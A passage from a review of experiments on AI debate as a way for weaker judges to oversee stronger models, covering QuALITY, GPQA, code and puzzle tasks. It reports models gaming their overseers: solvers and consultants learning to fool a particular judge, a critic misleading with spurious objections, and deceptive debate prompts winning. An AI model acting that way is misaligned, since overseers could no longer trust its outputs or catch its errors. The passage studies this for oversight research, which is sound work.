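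Judge accuracy rose with debater skill both on questions that the debater could answer itself and on those it couldn't. When Arnesen and colleagues asked the imitation-trained model which side it would prefer to defend, it chose the correct answer 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on those questions and 65.7% of debates on the rest. Arguing for each answer seems to have brought out evidence that the model didn't use when choosing for itself, although nobody had trained it to choose well.

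### A judge that is harder to fool

Arnesen and colleagues also criticise the consultancy baseline in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The GPT-4-Turbo judge in that experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, even though the consultants were right only half the time. Such a judge will score close to 50% regardless of the consultant's arguments, which makes debate look better than it should. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained their own GPT-4-Turbo judge on the verdicts and confidence levels of human judges from the two earlier studies. This judge was more accurate, and its stated probabilities were much closer to how often it was right.

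With this judge, debate led consultancy by 9 points, compared with 22 for the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study. The debaters were different too, but 9 points is close to the 10 that both studies with human judges found, so the criticism seems fair, though it doesn't affect Khan and colleagues' results with human judges.

### Does it matter that debaters can answer each other?

Arnesen and colleagues then added two kinds of consultancy in which the judge hears the case for both answers but the consultants never see each other's speeches. These are the average accuracies across all stages of training:

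| Procedure | What the judge does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Hears one consultant | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Hears a consultant for each answer separately, then averages the two verdicts | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Reads both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| Debate | Reads both sides, who can respond to each other | 77% |

Averaging helps when a judge is too trusting. Suppose A is the correct answer, and the judge gives it a probability of 80% after hearing A's consultant but only 35% after hearing B's, which on its own would lead to the wrong verdict. The average is 57.5%, so the judge gets the question right. Reading both cases together raises accuracy by another three points, presumably because the judge can compare the evidence.

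So seven of the nine points don't require the debaters to respond to each other. Even the last two may not come from rebuttals, because the consultants had trained without opponents, and Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training against an opponent discourages crude tricks. They also trained debaters for a single turn, in which no reply is possible, and judges were just as accurate as with two turns.

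Their sample transcript suggests why. The debaters disagree about whether a family is travelling through space as missionaries or to make money. In the second turn, each says the other has misinterpreted a character's words, then returns to its own case. Better rebuttals might have more effect. Irving and colleagues' original argument for debate relies on one side exposing the other's flaws, and so far the QuALITY experiments with AI debaters provide little evidence that this happens. The code and logic results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also provide little evidence of it, but they leave open whether rebuttals are useful during training.

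Having an opponent seems to affect what a model learns. After training, Arnesen and colleagues' debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this varied a lot. Almost everything the consultants quoted in their second speech repeated the first. GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge, largely agreed with the original judge about which debaters were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98) but much less about the consultants (0.51). This suggests that the consultants had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

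The RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues resembles consultancy training, except that the model chose which answer to defend. One of their two reward models was trained on human evaluations collected by Khan and colleagues. After RLHF with this reward model, human evaluators' overall error rate on QuALITY rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. This fits the consultancy results but is weak support for them, because Chandna and colleagues found faults in the set-up.

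### Results from 2025 and 2026

The more recent QuALITY work improves the debaters' instructions instead of training the models. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) began with 35 prompts describing debating strategies, such as appeals to reason, authority or emotion. In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed, the worse half dropped out, and a language model wrote variations on the survivors. In one version of the experiment, prompts survived by winning debates, while in the other, pairs of prompts survived by helping the judge find the correct answer.

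Prompts selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as prompts selected for accuracy, and their performance dropped less from the training questions to the new ones. This is encouraging because selecting for winning needs no answer key. The reported correlation between Elo and judge accuracy is high, at 0.89, but it comes from a run with ten questions. That run also included a family of prompts bred to be inept, which would strengthen almost any correlation between skill and accuracy. In another run, the "deception" family overtook the "rationality" family in the last two generations, so a longer contest might not have favoured honest styles.

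Researchers have continued to train models for debate, using mathematics problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models to solve problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The researchers had to limit the critic's length because it otherwise won nearly every time by writing more.

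Kenton and colleagues also found that when they weakened the judge further, the solver fooled it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this. Arnesen and colleagues saw no such benefit from a second turn on QuALITY, though they trained a much smaller model and their judge was stronger than the debaters.

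## Do the results hold when the judge is not missing a text?

The results hold only in part. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate still often beats consultancy, but the judge frequently does just as well by answering alone. Debate has helped some AI judges who had the full problem. In those cases, a critic could spot errors the judge would have missed, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of trusting them.

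### The case for QuALITY

Khan and colleagues tried debate in three settings and found that it helped only when there was an information gap, meaning that the debaters had the text and the judge did not. In that setting, the same model can play every role. Debate did not help with a capability gap, where everyone sees the same question but the debaters are a stronger model than the judge. It also did not help with no gap, where they had hoped that a model would answer better after arguing with itself.

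In one test, GPT-4 played every role in debates on ten existing benchmarks. On all but TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, debate did worse than the best way of asking a single model directly. When GPT-4 debated in front of a weaker judge, Claude 2, on tests such as the exam-style MMLU, the judge did no better than without the debate. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who can see the whole problem can rely on its own knowledge and ignore the arguments.

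They recommend QuALITY to other debate researchers for three reasons. A long story contains quotations that can be used to support either answer, the annotators' ratings let experimenters remove ambiguous questions, and a model assigned the best distractor seldom concedes because that answer is plausible. On MMLU and a set of algebra problems, debaters often conceded or pointed out the mistakes in their own false proofs, and changing the prompt did not stop them.

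Of these criteria, avoiding concessions makes the test harder for debate, but removing ambiguous questions makes it easier, because the honest side always has a clear case to make and usually a line in the story to support it. People supervising an AI system's research could not count on that. Another concern is that debate failed with two of the three gaps, and the main results come from the third.

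Khan and colleagues attributed the failures to the models of the time. Claude 2 was poor at weighing arguments, and on hard science questions GPT-4 did not know enough to argue persuasively for either answer. They expected trained debaters and harder questions to give better results, and advised testing the capability gap again with the next generation of models.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

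Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made the comparison on a much larger scale, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks, with two answer options per question. In three of the tasks, including QuALITY, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, had no hidden text, and the ninth used images that the judge could also see. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four different models served as judges.

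Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, although the main text and the appendix disagree about whether the difference on the image task was statistically significant. The comparison with a judge who simply answered the question was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, no text to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
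| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The two middle rows matter most for scalable oversight, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They show a small benefit at most. On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text, so debate only partly made up for the missing information.

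Kenton and colleagues regard the hidden text as an artificial handicap. A system more capable than its supervisors would probably surpass them in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, not just in having read something they hadn't. Supervisors might also lack a tool like the quote checker used on QuALITY, which confirms that a piece of evidence is genuine.

The judges' mistakes support this criticism. On QuALITY, judges usually erred because the honest debater had missed a decisive quote. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong, and in 11 the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. A better debater can find the missing quote, but can't do much for a judge who doesn't recognise a flaw when shown it. The sample is tiny, and six of 12 errors on TruthfulQA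 came instead from questions that could reasonably be read in more than one way.

On the tasks with a hidden text, judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but there was no clear trend on the other tasks.

The models in these experiments were prompted to debate rather than trained to, and none of the judges were human. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges were at a disadvantage, because developers train models extensively to answer questions but hardly at all to judge debates.

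### When the expert chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so beating it may not mean much. They therefore looked separately at sessions in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, called open consultancy. In open debate, one debater defends its own choice and an opponent defends the other answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text and 84% of the text-only questions without one.

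On the tasks with a hidden text, judges were now more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. But they believed the consultant about as readily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, and they caught far more of the wrong choices in debate.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. If the expert is right 88% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 88%. Suppose that in a debate the judge accepts 90% of the expert's correct choices and rejects half of its wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.5, or about 85%. This is about three points lower than always agreeing, but the judge catches half of the expert's errors. Catching errors matters more for training than those three points, because a model rewarded for its mistakes will learn to repeat them.

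There is still a reason to compare debate with a single expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. But that similarity doesn't justify making the expert wrong half the time.

### Questions that require real expertise

Pang also co-authored GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues, including Michael and Bowman, released in 2023. Specialists wrote and checked the graduate-level questions, which are hard to answer by searching the web. Experimenters don't have to hide anything from the judge, because someone who isn't a chemist can read a whole chemistry question and still not know which answer is right. As on QuALITY, they can mark the judge's choice, here by comparing it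 with the specialists' answer.

The debaters need the expertise too, and Khan and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters ran out of things to say because they lacked it. Kenton and colleagues used GPQA both unchanged and with debaters who could read a specialist's explanation that the judge couldn't see. The second version keeps the same questions but turns the knowledge gap back into an information gap.

Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this group did not get positive results for debate on tasks like GPQA and MMLU, where no text is hidden from the judge. That is slightly harsh, since there was a small gain with GPT-3.5 as judge, but the gain was an average over five tasks and barely significant.

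### New tests in 2026

By 2026 debaters were far stronger, so researchers could test Khan and colleagues' explanation for the earlier failures. Three studies published that year created a gap between the debaters and the judge without hiding a text, and none of them used QuALITY.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May, used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge, who could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline, open consultancy, was the same procedure without the critic.

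The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. Each score combines how many of those solutions the judge finds with how often it is right when it says it has found one. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only about 41%. The last column shows how much the critic added:

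| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Some of these gaps in ability are large. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge usually tested the critic's objection. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what it had been told. With the gpt-oss models, the judge did some checking of its own in 82%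 of the correct verdicts reviewed under consultancy, but in only 31% with a critic.

The paper acknowledges that this explanation is a hypothesis, since there are only five pairings. It also depends on the objection being something the judge can check, such as an input that makes a program fail, which is in some ways equivalent to a verified quote. The paper suggests that some of debate's gains on QuALITY come from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge verify an answer.

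The results on expert questions were worse. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took questions from GPQA and two other very difficult tests, and kept 620 cases in which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker:

| Procedure | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
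| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both experts argue separately | 57.0% |
| Experts try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

Debate seems to help compared with the judge alone, but picking one of the experts' two answers at random would have scored 50%. Results also varied a lot around the average. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini was right in 64% of debates between one pair of experts and 69% between the other. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three tests, neither judge reached 45%.

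In the procedure that did best, the experts look for the specific point they disagree on, and either may adopt the other's answer. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, then almost always accepted their answer, so it did very little supervising. Always trusting the stronger expert of each pair would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of the procedures. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts reason in good faith, but debate was designed to work without that assumption. They call information asymmetry a poor proxy for a difference in capability, and their debate results support this, but only for very weak judges. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than their own method.

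*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October, is the only one of the three with human judges. Its 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and roughly half began with a false belief about the subject. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), while in consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

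This is encouraging because the participants lacked knowledge rather than a document. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

Most model judges in the same study already knew the answers. GPT-5.2 started at 84.9% and reached 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The paper's explanation is that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change the judge's mind. If so, hiding the story from the judge creates the conditions in which debate works best.

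All three studies tested debate without training the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a mathematics experiment that trained a model with a critic and hid nothing from the judge. Accuracy was two points higher than with training on an AI judge's verdicts alone, which closed about 45% of the gap to training on the correct answers. Accuracy also rose in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

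### Does the judge already know the story?

Hiding the text only works if the judge hasn't read it, and the QuALITY stories are on the web, where developers collect training data. Khan and colleagues' naive judge was partly a check for this. GPT-4-Turbo did no better than guessing in that role, so there was no sign that it knew the answers, though this doesn't show whether later models know them.

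*Speak, Memory* (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised works of fiction, especially ones that are popular on the web. Obscure magazine stories from the 1950s should be less likely to have been memorised than famous novels, but a model can have an advantage without being able to recite a story. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), a small model, Llama 3 8B, correctly answered 39.5% of QuALITY's four-option questions without the texts. After further training on synthetic material derived from the texts, it correctly answered 56.2%. Pang and colleagues' model did slightly better than 39.5% from the questions and options alone, so the first figure isn't evidence of memorisation. But the increase shows that a model can absorb enough about these stories in training to answer questions about them later.

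If a judge model can recall the story from its training data, its accuracy after a debate will overstate how well debate works. Comparing it with the same model's accuracy as a naive judge removes much of this error, but perhaps not all, because a few verified quotes might trigger recall when the question alone did not. Stories written after the judge's training data was collected would be a safer test.
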